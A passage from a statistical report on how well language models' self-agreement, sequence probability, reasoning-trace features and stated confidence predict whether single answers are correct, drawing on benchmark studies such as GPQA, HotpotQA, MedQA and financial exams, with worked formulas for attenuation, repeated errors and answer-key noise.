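On GPQA, GPT-4.1 had the highest self-agreement but was no more accurate than mini. Its agreement was at least .80 in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those (interval 40% to 56%). From these figures, about 52% of its high-agreement answers were right, compared with about 35% of the others. Agreement was therefore somewhat informative, but accepting only the high-agreement answers would have raised accuracy by just four points. By the same calculation, 72% of the high-agreement answers from mini with step-by-step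 reasoning were right, compared with 38% of the others. Many of GPT-4.1's mistakes were wrong answers that it gave repeatedly. On 28% of the GPQA questions, it was consistently wrong for every runner who tested it.

On the same questions, GPT-4.1's correlation was lower than mini's by .18 on GPQA (interval .03 to .31) and by .26 on AIME (.12 to .40). Ding chose to emphasize this comparison after seeing earlier analyses, so it needs confirmation on new data.

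A smaller test, with recorded model versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, partly confirmed these results. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (.89 against .82), and both models had an accuracy of .48. GPT-4.1's correlation was again lower (.35 against .41), but the interval for the difference ran from −.37 to .26. The test therefore supports the finding that GPT-4.1 is more consistent without being more accurate, but it is too small to show that GPT-4.1's agreement predicts correctness less well.

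Ding also drew ten samples per question from three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. The correlations were .29 for Haiku 4.5, .74 for Sonnet 4.6 and .44 for Opus 4.7. Sonnet's correlation was strong, with an interval of .54 to .90. It got 37% of all the questions wrong, but only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Opus, the largest of the three, had the highest agreement (.94), but it got 42% of the questions wrong, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding couldn't control the temperature in this test, and 48 questions are too few to rank the models by accuracy.

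The main study has other weaknesses. Students in the same course may have shared code, and they didn't record which model versions they used or when. Some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key, which makes a model look confidently wrong when it isn't. The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and, unlike many newer models, weren't trained to reason at length before answering. The Claude models did reason internally, so Sonnet's .74 may be a better guide to newer models than GPT-4.1's .20, but it is a single result.

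### Easy questions and hard questions

A positive within-model correlation can arise just because some questions are easier than others. Suppose half of C's 1,000 questions are easy, and on those it is right 85% of the time and agrees with itself 90% of the time. On the hard half, it is right 35% of the time and agrees with itself 50% of the time. Suppose also that within each half, agreement is unrelated to being right. C's overall accuracy and consistency are still .60 and .70. It is right on 470 of the 700 questions where it agrees with itself (67%) and on 130 of the other 300 (43%), which gives a correlation of .22. On the hard questions alone, the correlation would be zero.

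Mehta tested for this with four language-model agents, which searched a small set of documents, read some of them and then answered. Each model answered 200 questions ten times. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several texts. For each model and question, Mehta counted the different sequences of actions in the ten runs, then compared accuracy on questions with at most two sequences (consistent) and questions with at least four (inconsistent). Mehta measured each question's difficulty by the four models' average accuracy on it and grouped the questions into 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a positive gap means that the model was right more often on its consistent questions.

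| Model | Right if consistent | Right if inconsistent | Gap, all | Gap, easy | Gap, medium | Gap, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

Nearly all the gaps within bands are smaller than the overall gaps, so difficulty explains much of the relation. But most of them are positive, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it. The medium and hard bands contain few questions, and some of their gaps are based on fewer than ten consistent questions.

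The negative gaps for hard questions seem to result from the way Mehta scored answers. An answer counted as right if it contained the key's answer or was contained in it, so "Pasek and Paul" was marked wrong when the key had "Pasek & Paul". When Mehta instead required enough words to overlap, the gaps for hard questions became positive for all four models, ranging from 9 to 16 points. Still, most of the consistent answers marked wrong on hard questions were real mistakes, and about 30% differed from the key only in wording.

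Mehta also computed the partial correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy, controlling for difficulty. It was −.49 for Gemini, −.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and .01 for Claude. Negative values mean that more consistent behaviour went with higher accuracy. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, because Claude was right on more than 90% of the easy questions whether or not it was consistent, which left little room for a difference. This is plausible, but GPT-5 was almost as accurate overall as Claude (80% against 82%), and with 200 questions the difference between −.16 and .01 could be due to chance.

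The measure of difficulty is flawed because each model's own results make up a quarter of it. If only Gemini fails on a question, that failure makes the question count as harder. Adjusting for difficulty then removes some of the relation it is supposed to reveal. An evaluator can avoid this by computing difficulty from the other models only.

The correlation is useful for some purposes even though question difficulty produces it. A reviewer who can check only some of C's answers should start with the inconsistent ones, even if those are wrong only because their questions are hard. But the correlation will be weaker on new questions that vary less in difficulty than the ones used to measure it.

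In Mehta's study, accuracy was much higher on unanimous answers for three of the four models. When three runs of Llama, GPT-5 or Claude gave the same answer, it was right 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs on all questions. The three runs agreed on 54% to 62% of the questions. For Llama, these figures imply that a single run was right only about 58% of the time on the remaining questions. Gemini had the largest gap in the table, so its actions were a good guide to whether it was right, but agreement among its answers added little, with unanimous answers right 73% of the time and single runs 72%.

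### Choosing among responses to the same question

Difficulty can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question, since it is the same for both. Suppose C answers an easy question four times. The three right responses score 80, 85 and 90 on some measure, and the wrong one scores 85. On a hard question, the one right response scores 45 and the wrong ones score 40, 45 and 50. Over all eight responses, the correlation between score and correctness is .49, because the easy question has both higher scores and more right responses. But on each question, the right responses score the same on average as the wrong ones. The within-question correlation is zero, and picking the response with the highest score would work no better than picking at random.

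Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared the two levels using sequence probability, the probability that a model assigns to its whole response. It is the product of the probabilities of all the pieces of text (tokens) in the response:

p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Sequence probability, like other scores based on token probabilities, isn't strictly a black-box measure. It also falls as a response gets longer. If every token has a probability of .99, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of .37 and one of 300 tokens has .05. Harder problems could therefore get lower sequence probabilities just because their solutions are longer, which would make sequence probability look like a measure of difficulty.

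Zenn and Geiping tested models from the Qwen and Olmo families on six benchmarks. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable responses were usually right more often, at least for models trained further after their initial training on text. In one example, on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the correlation was nearly perfect, but Zenn and Geiping had first sorted the responses into ten groups by probability and averaged each group. As with Robinson's regions, averaging can greatly strengthen a correlation. If the share of right answers rose evenly from .55 in the lowest group to .65 in the highest, the correlation would be 1 over the ten groups but only about .07 over single responses. The grouped correlation shows that the relation exists, but it doesn't measure how well probability predicts whether a single response is right.

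Zenn and Geiping measured the correlation between sequence probability and correctness within each question, using 32 responses per prompt. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where the average was positive. They tended to be higher for prompts that the model answered correctly more often. Weighting votes by sequence probability often did worse than a simple majority vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues improved the vote by weighting responses by other kinds of confidence, including stated confidence, so the poor results for sequence probability don't rule out other measures.

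Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found a measure that does differ between right and wrong responses to the same question. They studied reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Ten models produced 16 traces for each of 300 mathematics questions and 198 GPQA questions. They centred the data as described earlier, but by question instead of by model, and correlated the measure with correctness over all questions, except those on which the traces were all right or all wrong.

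Their best measure was the failed-step fraction, the share of a trace's steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked the abandoned ones without seeing the correct answer. Traces with a lower fraction were right significantly more often in all ten models, on both the mathematics and the GPQA questions. Shorter traces were also right more often in most models. For nine of the models, the 16 traces came from four temperature settings, which could have affected both the number of failed steps and the accuracy. The tenth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used a single temperature and still showed the relation.

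Feng and colleagues then used the failed-step fraction to choose responses. Each model generated 64 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and the researchers took the answer from the trace with the lowest fraction. For every model, this answer was right more often than one from a randomly chosen trace, with gains of roughly 5% to 13%. They didn't compare this method with the obvious alternative, a majority vote over the 64 answers, which doesn't require a second model to read every trace.

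They also tested whether failed attempts cause errors. They cut off wrong traces right after an abandoned attempt and had the model continue with that attempt either kept or removed. Removing it raised the share of right answers from 10% to 24% for DeepSeek R1 and from 17% to 27% for gpt-oss-120b. Leaving a failed attempt in the text therefore seems to make later errors more likely, which would explain why the measure works within a question.

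### Stated confidence

Mehta compared stated confidence with agreement on 100 of the HotpotQA questions. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, agreement had AUROCs of .65 to .74 and stated confidence had AUROCs of .48 to .55, where .50 is chance. Adding stated confidence to agreement didn't improve the predictions. Ding made a smaller comparison, with GPT-4.1 mini and 50 GPQA questions. Correctness had a correlation of .31 with agreement and .21 with stated confidence, but the intervals overlapped widely. The software found no readable confidence in the model's responses to 11 of the questions.

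*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence in 13 models on four benchmarks. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and stated its confidence in the choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Three other language models judged the same two solutions, and the choice counted as correct if most of them agreed with it. Over 17,420 decisions, average confidence was only .005 higher for correct choices than for wrong ones.

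The results for each model and benchmark are more informative than this pooled figure. In 21 of the 52 model-benchmark pairs, the model was more confident when it was wrong. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, this would happen in about 26 pairs.

The judges may have been wrong, and when both solutions are equally good, there is no correct choice. But on the decisions where all three judges agreed, the gap was still only .008. A more serious limitation is that most of the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and did little better than guessing. In the main comparison, 11 of them matched the judges 50% to 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Such a model has little basis for distinguishing its correct choices from its incorrect ones, so the result may not hold for stronger models or easier tasks.

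Lee asked six models to match texts to their writers. All but GPT-4o were newer and larger, but stated confidence again predicted accuracy poorly. The table combines results from four ways of presenting the task.

| Model | Average confidence (0–100) | SD of confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | .12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −.02 |
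| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | .02 |

Differences between the models account for about 60% of the variance in confidence, so stated confidence is a better indicator of which model answered than of whether the answer is right. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, a reviewer who checked the least confident answers first would have found fewer mistakes than one who checked answers at random.

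With only three texts, these correlations could depend on just one of them. If a model is most confident about a text it usually gets wrong, its correlation will be negative even if its confidence would predict its accuracy well on most other texts. The *p*-values are also calculated as if the three answers in each session were independent, although a model that assigns one writer wrongly must get at least one other wrong too.

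The cross-model correlation in Lee's data is about −.5, but its Fisher interval runs from −.94 to .51, so even its sign is uncertain.

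## Why the correlation within a model is often weak

Most of the within-model correlations in the previous chapter are below .5, and a few are negative. A correlation can be low because the measure is poor, but also because of chance in the answers, too few samples, questions that are all equally easy, or mistakes in the answer key. An evaluator who wants a stronger correlation needs to know which of these is the cause, because taking more samples helps with only some of them.

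### Chance in single answers

Suppose a model answers question *i* correctly with probability pᵢ, and a measure gives exactly pᵢ for every question. No other score for the question could predict its answers better. Still, when pᵢ is .7, three answers in ten are wrong, and nothing about the question indicates which three. If the evaluator scores one answer per question, the correlation can't be higher than

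highest possible r = SD(p)/√[p̄(1 − p̄)]

where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ and SD(p) their standard deviation. The luck in an answer is unrelated to pᵢ, so the covariance between pᵢ and correctness is just the variance of pᵢ. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the formula.

If p is spread evenly from .5 to .9, its mean is .7 and its standard deviation is .115, so the limit is .115/.458, or .25. The corresponding AUROC is .66. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the limit is .58. The limit reaches 1 only if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. A correlation of .20 is therefore close to the limit in the first case but well below it in the second.

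The evaluator can find the limit for real data by scoring two separate answers to each question and correlating their correctness across questions. The limit is the square root of this correlation. In the example, the correlation would be about .06, which gives a limit of about .25. If a measure is already close to the limit, a better question-level score can't improve the correlation much. A measure that differs between responses to the same question, such as the failed-step fraction, can exceed the limit.

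Averaging over questions removes most of this noise, which is one reason correlations across models look much stronger. In the example, the standard deviation due to luck is about .44 for the score of a single answer but only .014 for a model's accuracy over 1,000 questions. The accuracies in the six-model table have a standard deviation of .17, so luck of this size would weaken their correlation with agreement by less than 1%.

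Within one model, the evaluator can average several answers to each question. The limit in the example then rises from .25 to .64 with 10 answers and .88 with 50. The higher correlation better shows how closely the measure follows p. Averaging doesn't help a user who receives only one answer, because that answer is as uncertain as before.

### Noise in the measure

Spearman's attenuation formula, used above for models, also applies to questions. It multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With one answer per question, the reliability of correctness is the square of the chance limit, or .063 in the example. If the measure has a reliability of .67, its correlation with correctness can reach only √(.67 × .063), or about .21, even if the measure would equal p without its random error.

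An evaluator can estimate the reliability of agreement with a split-half check. The evaluator randomly divides each question's ten samples into two sets of five, computes agreement in each set and correlates the two results across questions. If this correlation is *r*, the reliability of agreement based on all ten samples is about 2r/(1 + r). For example, an *r* of .50 gives a reliability of .67. An observed correlation of .25 between agreement and correctness would then rise to .25/√.67, or .31, if the evaluator could draw unlimited samples.

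Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, used such a check on people. In their study, 36 participants rated how likely they were to recognize the answers to general-knowledge questions. For each question, they correlated the strength of a person's rating with the share of other people who leaned the same way. These correlations ranged from −.41 to .90. Because that spread could have been noise, they split the participants into two groups and repeated the calculation in each. The questions' results in the two groups correlated at .53, and they conclude that the differences between questions are stable. By the formula above, the reliability for all participants is about .69, so roughly 30% of the variation would still be noise.

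The check detects only random error. A model that gives the same wrong answer in both halves will look perfectly reliable.

### Little variation

Consistency can correlate only weakly with accuracy when it barely varies between questions. Suppose model C's answers agree on 950 of 1,000 questions and disagree on 50, and that all 50 of those answers are wrong, so disagreement always indicates an error. If 600 answers are correct in total, 350 of the consistent answers are also wrong, and the correlation is only .28, with an AUROC of .56.

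The formula for a narrower range of models shows how much the correlation falls in less extreme cases. A correlation of .40 falls to .21 if the spread of the measure is half as wide, and to .11 if it is a quarter as wide. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 had high agreement on most questions, so the measure varied too little. Mehta attributed Claude's weak result to too little variation in correctness.

A histogram of the measure shows whether it varies too little, as does the share of answers with the highest possible score. More samples can help if the model's answers do vary, but too rarely for a few samples to show it. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 60% of cases, but 50 samples will all agree in only 8%. With 50 samples, the evaluator can distinguish most such questions from those on which the model never varies. A finer scale for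 stated confidence doesn't guarantee more variation. Gemma 4 31B, for example, nearly always gave 100 on a scale from 0 to 100.

It can be hard to tell whether a correlation is weak because of little variation or because of chance. In another analysis, Koriat and Yehudai found that the strength of a person's judgement of an item predicted other people's judgements of it better than it predicted the person's own later judgement. They attribute this to a reduced range in the within-person data. But the person's later judgement was a single yes-or-no answer, while the other people's judgements were combined into a percentage. Chance limits how well a single answer can be predicted, which may explain part of the difference.

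### Repeated errors

Repeated errors can reverse a positive correlation, whereas the causes so far can only weaken it. If a question has two options and the model chooses the correct one with probability *p*, agreement over many samples is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Agreement falls as *p* drops from 1 to .5, then rises again as the model chooses the wrong option more often. Three questions with *p* of .9, .6 and .1 have agreements of .9, .6 and .9. The correlation between agreement and *p* is −.14, even though agreement contains no random error here.

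The correlation between agreement and *p* depends on how many questions have a *p* below .5. If *p* is spread evenly from .5 to 1, agreement equals *p* and the correlation is 1. The correlation is .63 if *p* is spread evenly from .2 to 1, and zero if *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With more than two options, the correlation also depends on whether the model's errors concentrate on one wrong option. If the third question above had four options and the wrong answers were divided equally among the three wrong options, its agreement would be .3 instead of .9, and the correlation would be .99.

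Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

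They then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. One method, semantic entropy, measures how widely the meanings of the sampled answers vary. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was .82 to .92 on inconsistent errors and .36 to .54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are largely due to how self-consistent errors are defined. They always have full agreement, while some correct answers don't, so a method based on agreement can hardly do better than chance. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. When the models judged whether their own answers were true, the AUROC was .67 to .85 on inconsistent errors and .53 to .75 on self-consistent ones.

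As a model improves, a larger share of its remaining errors may therefore be hard to detect. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors, with an AUROC of .90, and 100 self-consistent ones, with an AUROC of .45. The AUROC for all its errors is the weighted average, .79. If a larger model makes 100 errors of each kind and the two AUROCs stay the same, its overall AUROC is .68. Its agreement is then a worse guide to which answers are right, even though it is more accurate than the small model.

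Higher consistency can accompany a greater risk of mistakes, even when consistency means more than repeating an answer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models apply a concept in the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, higher consistency went with greater vulnerability to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the analysis controlled for benchmark performance.

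Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) asked 41 students 105 two-option general-knowledge questions and deliberately included many misleading ones. The students rated their confidence from 50% to 100% and later answered all the questions again. Koriat used gamma, a rank correlation that ignores ties, to measure how confidence related to correctness within each student.

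| Questions | Number | Average gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Most students chose the right answer | 35 | .47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | .04 |
| Most students chose the wrong answer | 13 | −.24 |
| All | 105 | .24 |

On the questions that most students got wrong, 22.9% of answers were right, but average confidence was 69.2%. Students were also more likely to repeat a wrong answer to these questions than a right one. They were more confident when they chose the popular answer, whether or not it was correct. According to *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions*, researchers have found the negative correlation between confidence and accuracy on such questions in about 20 tasks.

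Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains this by how people choose answers. Someone choosing an answer recalls several considerations, and is more confident the more consistently they favour that answer. People with similar experience draw on similar considerations, so the same answer tends to be popular, quick and stable. Confidence therefore indicates whether the person would choose the answer again, and indicates correctness only to the extent that people's usual answers are correct. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* reaches a similar conclusion about vision.

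Koriat warns that the overall correlation of .24 is a poor guide to everyday questions, because the question set had unusually many misleading ones. Similarly, a language model can have a low correlation on a benchmark made up of questions that models tend to get wrong, but a higher one on ordinary questions.

An evaluator can look for repeated errors by plotting each question's share of correct samples against the agreement among its samples. If many questions have high agreement but almost no correct samples, drawing more samples won't improve the correlation. Without an answer key, a second model can help find these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Kim and colleagues found much more overlap between models, but they looked at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong.

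### What stated confidence expresses

Stated confidence may be a poor guide to correctness because it instead reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran tested this explanation by having models answer a question and state their confidence. Later, the models saw their answer again and chose between giving it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". On average over 46 combinations of models, datasets and prompts, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC .16 higher.

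A gap like this could arise even if confidence were perfectly calibrated. Suppose stated confidence equals *p*, the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose also that *p* is spread evenly from .5 to .9 and that the model commits to its answer exactly when *p* is above .7. Confidence then predicts whether the model commits with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness with an AUROC of only .66, because whether an answer with a given *p* turns out correct is a matter of chance.

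Kumaran therefore compared stated confidence with a score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, which had almost no such gap. After removing the part of stated confidence that this score explained, Kumaran found that the rest still predicted the later choice in models that didn't reason at length (median AUROC .64) but not correctness (.49). This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something unrelated to correctness. It assumes that the option probabilities capture most of the information the model has about whether its answer is correct. That is less plausible for reasoning models, in which stated confidence predicted correctness better than the probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. The models also withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so their readiness to commit was related to correctness too.

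Training can make confidence more accurate, but possibly only on familiar topics. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model assigned to the right option, which is *p*. Before training, stated confidence correlated with *p* at .04 on average. Randomness in individual answers can't explain this low correlation, because it doesn't affect *p*. After training, the correlation was .73, but the trained score came from the models' internals, so it isn't a black-box measure.

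On medical topics left out of the training, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at .81 with accuracy but at .94 with the consistency of its answers. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic questions similar to those in the training, its confidence correlated at .99 with accuracy and .84 with consistency. Across models and datasets, Yax and colleagues likewise found that the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy. They suggest that a model can learn how well it does on familiar topics, but elsewhere can judge only by how firmly it holds its beliefs. Their models answered without written reasoning, so we don't yet know whether larger reasoning models behave the same way.

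An evaluator can test whether stated confidence helps detect repeated errors by looking only at questions where the model consistently gives the same answer. If confidence is as high on the wrong answers as on the right ones, it doesn't help, even if it correlates positively with correctness over all questions.

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the answer key can make a good measure of consistency or confidence look weak. If the key mismarks a random share *e* of the answers, the measure's covariance with correctness is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. For a model with an accuracy of .60, a correlation of .40 would fall to about .36 with 5% of the answers mismarked and to about .32 with 10%.

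Errors in the answer key lower the correlation more when they mainly affect consistent answers. In the version of model C with a correlation of .15, 454 of the 700 consistent answers are right. If the key wrongly marks 30 of these as incorrect, the correlation falls to .11. Thirty errors spread at random over all 1,000 answers would lower it only to .14.

Automatic marking can produce many errors of the more harmful kind. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) cites a test in which a rule-based program marked answers to reasoning questions with only 66.95% accuracy. The program failed mainly on answers that were algebraically equivalent to the key but written differently. A model that always wrote its correct answer in such a form would appear to make the same error every time.

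Experts can find errors in the answer key by rechecking a random sample of the consistent answers that it marks as wrong. They should also recheck some that it marks as right, because correcting only the first kind of error would make consistency look like a better predictor of accuracy than it is.

### What more samples can cure

Taking more samples reduces random error in the consistency measure and can reveal small differences in agreement. If the evaluator scores accuracy as the share of correct samples, it also reduces random error in the accuracy measure. But more samples can't correct errors in the answer key, or turn a measure of the model's readiness to commit to an answer into an estimate of whether the answer is correct. They also don't remove errors that the model repeats from sample to sample.

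Zhang and Martinez measured how much a model's repeated judgements add to its first. They had seven models with one to 32 billion parameters judge whether proposed answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer under each of three prompts. People had already labelled the answers, so the researchers could calculate the correlation (ρ) between repeated judgements among answers with the same true label. On the main set, ρ ranged from .50 to .93. By the formula Kohli used for votes by different models, ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least repetitive model, whose ρ was .503, 20 judgements would be worth only 1.89, and the limit for any number of judgements is 1/ρ, or 1.99. Ten judgements therefore show fairly precisely how a model tends to judge an answer, but they give only a little more evidence than one judgement about whether the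 model is right.

Treating the repetitions as independent made the language models look more accurate than they were. Zhang and Martinez fitted a statistical model with this assumption to estimate, without the human labels, how often each language model accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. The statistical model underestimated the sum of these two error rates in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset, typically by .31. In seven combinations, all without a reference solution in the prompt, the language models accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. In those seven, even an improved statistical model that accounted for the repetition ranked the answers worse than chance, with an average AUROC of .37.

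The effects of these causes multiply. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with *p* spread evenly from .2 to 1, so that its accuracy is .60, the same as model C's.

| What the evaluator correlates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| *p* itself with *p* | 1 |
| Agreement over unlimited samples with *p* | .63 |
| The same agreement with the correctness of one answer | .30 |
| Agreement with a reliability of .75 with the correctness of one answer | .26 |
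| The same, with 5% of the marks wrong at random | .23 |

Computing the measure from unlimited samples would raise the last figure only from .23 to .27. A measure with the same reliability that tracked *p* instead of agreement, and so gave low scores to repeated errors, would raise it to .37.

Detecting errors that a model repeats consistently probably requires information from outside the model. Tan and colleagues trained a small network to recognize errors from a model's internal states. Its AUROC on these self-consistent errors was .75 to .86, which rose to .81 to .93 when they added the internal states of a second model processing the same answer. This method requires labelled answers for training and access to internal states. Evaluators with only black-box access can't use it, but they can still ask a second model the same questions.

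## From a correlation to a verdict on a single response

The within-model correlation helps to estimate how likely a single answer from model C is to be right, but only in combination with the model's overall accuracy. A consistent answer from a poor model can be less likely to be right than an inconsistent one from a good model.

### The chance that an answer is right

Let *p* be a model's accuracy, *q* the share of questions on which its repeated answers agree, and *r* the correlation between agreement and correctness. Then

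chance of being right if the answers agree = p + r√[p(1 − p)] × √[(1 − q)/q]

chance of being right if they disagree = p − r√[p(1 − p)] × √[q/(1 − q)]

Both formulas start from the model's accuracy and adjust it according to whether the responses agree. For C, with a correlation of .15, agreement adds .15 × .49 × .65, or about .05, which raises the chance from .60 to .65. Disagreement subtracts .15 × .49 × 1.53, or about .11, which lowers it to .49. The adjustment for disagreement is larger because disagreement is rarer and the two adjustments have to cancel out over all questions.

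The next table gives the results for all six models if each has a within-model correlation of .15.

| Model | Accuracy | Right if its answers agree | Right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 47% | 32% |
| B | 50% | 58% | 43% |
| C | 60% | 65% | 49% |
| D | 70% | 76% | 62% |
| E | 80% | 83% | 68% |
| F | 90% | 92% | 79% |

F's inconsistent answers are right 79% of the time, while A's consistent answers are right only 47% of the time. F's inconsistent answers are even right slightly more often than D's consistent ones. Doubling the correlation to .30 would narrow the gap between F and A, but F's inconsistent answers would still be right more often than A's consistent ones (69% against 53%).

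A model's average consistency and accuracy also limit how reliable its consistent answers can be. C gives consistent answers to 700 of 1,000 questions but is right on only 600. Even if all 600 right answers were consistent, the highest correlation these averages allow, 100 of the 700 consistent answers would be wrong.

If the measure has many values, as stated confidence can, a straight-line approximation adds r√[p(1 − p)] to p for every standard deviation the score is above the model's average. With a correlation of .15, an answer from C that scores one standard deviation above average has about a .67 chance of being right, and one that scores two above has about a .75 chance. The approximation is inaccurate for chances near 0 or 1 and can give values outside that range.

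Odds make it easier to see what happens when the questions change. Of C's 600 right answers, 454 (75.7%) are consistent, compared with 246 of its 400 wrong answers (61.5%), so right answers are 1.23 times as likely to be consistent as wrong ones. C's overall odds of being right are .60/.40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by 1.23 gives the odds for a consistent answer, 1.85, which is the same probability of .65 as before. If C's accuracy drops to .30 on harder questions and the ratio stays at 1.23, a consistent answer is right only about 35% of the time. The ratio may also fall, because a model can make more repeated errors on hard questions.

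### Ten repetitions of medical exam questions

Real models can differ as much as A and F do. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each question ten times and counted a model as sure of an answer if it gave that answer at least nine times. One of their two benchmarks, MedQA, has 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam.

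At a temperature of 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small model with extra medical training, gave sure answers to 60% of these questions, and 79% of those answers were right. On the other 40%, its most frequent answer was right about 62% of the time. BioMistral-7B, another small medical model, gave sure answers to 75% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, but only 34% of those were right. An unsure answer from the first model was therefore much more likely to be right than a sure answer from the second. The first model's within-model correlation, calculated from the published percentages, is about .17, close to the .15 assumed for C.

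The 62% is somewhat inflated because Pinhanez and colleagues counted an unsure question as right if the correct option tied for most frequent. But the model's average accuracy over single responses was .70, which implies that even single responses to its unsure questions were right more than half the time.

Across the models tested on MedQA at the lowest temperature, the share of sure answers that were right correlated at .91 with overall accuracy. Part of this correlation arises because the two measures overlap, since sure answers make up most of many models' answers at that temperature. In the results row for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the percentages also imply that 57% of the sure answers were right, but the listed figure is 39%. On MMLU-Redux, the other benchmark, which tests general knowledge, the correlation was .70 at the lowest temperature and only .08 and .18 at the higher ones.

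Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the same question agreed too often for agreement to help much in predicting accuracy. At the lowest temperature, the model was classed as sure on 98% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and those answers were right 81% of the time, compared with 80.5% for all its answers.

### Consistent answers to financial questions

The financial study by Zhang and colleagues shows what a moderate correlation means for two much more accurate models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It used 200 questions from each of four sources: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, the Chartered Market Technician exam, and FinQA, a set of calculations from financial tables. For each kind of variation, the researchers compared a model's answer to the original question with its answers to three variants. They counted the four answers as consistent if they scored at least .80 on a scale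 from 0 (all different) to 1 (all the same).

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

These counts give a correlation of .30 between consistency and correctness. The consistent answers are right 94% of the time, mainly because the models are right on 91% of all rows. If model C had the same correlation, its consistent answers would be right 70% of the time.

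The accepted set consists of the answers that pass a threshold on the measure and that the user trusts without further checking. In this study, it contains 90% of the answers and 60% of the errors. Accepting only consistent answers cuts the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but leaves most of the errors unchecked. Consistency is still useful for choosing which answers to review. A reviewer who checks the least consistent 10% finds 40% of the errors, about four times as many as by checking a random 10%.

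The share of errors that the filter accepts depends heavily on the type of question. It was 48% for the first level of the CFA exam and 83% for FinQA, although the overall error rates were similar (about 8% and 9%). An evaluator who tested the filter only on the exam questions would have greatly underestimated the share of FinQA errors it accepts.

The 23,170 rows are far from independent, since they come from only 800 questions. Each question has an average of 29 rows because the study includes two models, several ways of generating the variants and up to ten kinds of variation. One question that a model misunderstands can therefore add many errors to the table. The margin of error on the accepted set's 5.8% error rate would be about 0.3 percentage points if the rows were independent, but about 1.7 points if all rows for a question were right or wrong together. The .30 correlation also pools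 both models and all four sources.

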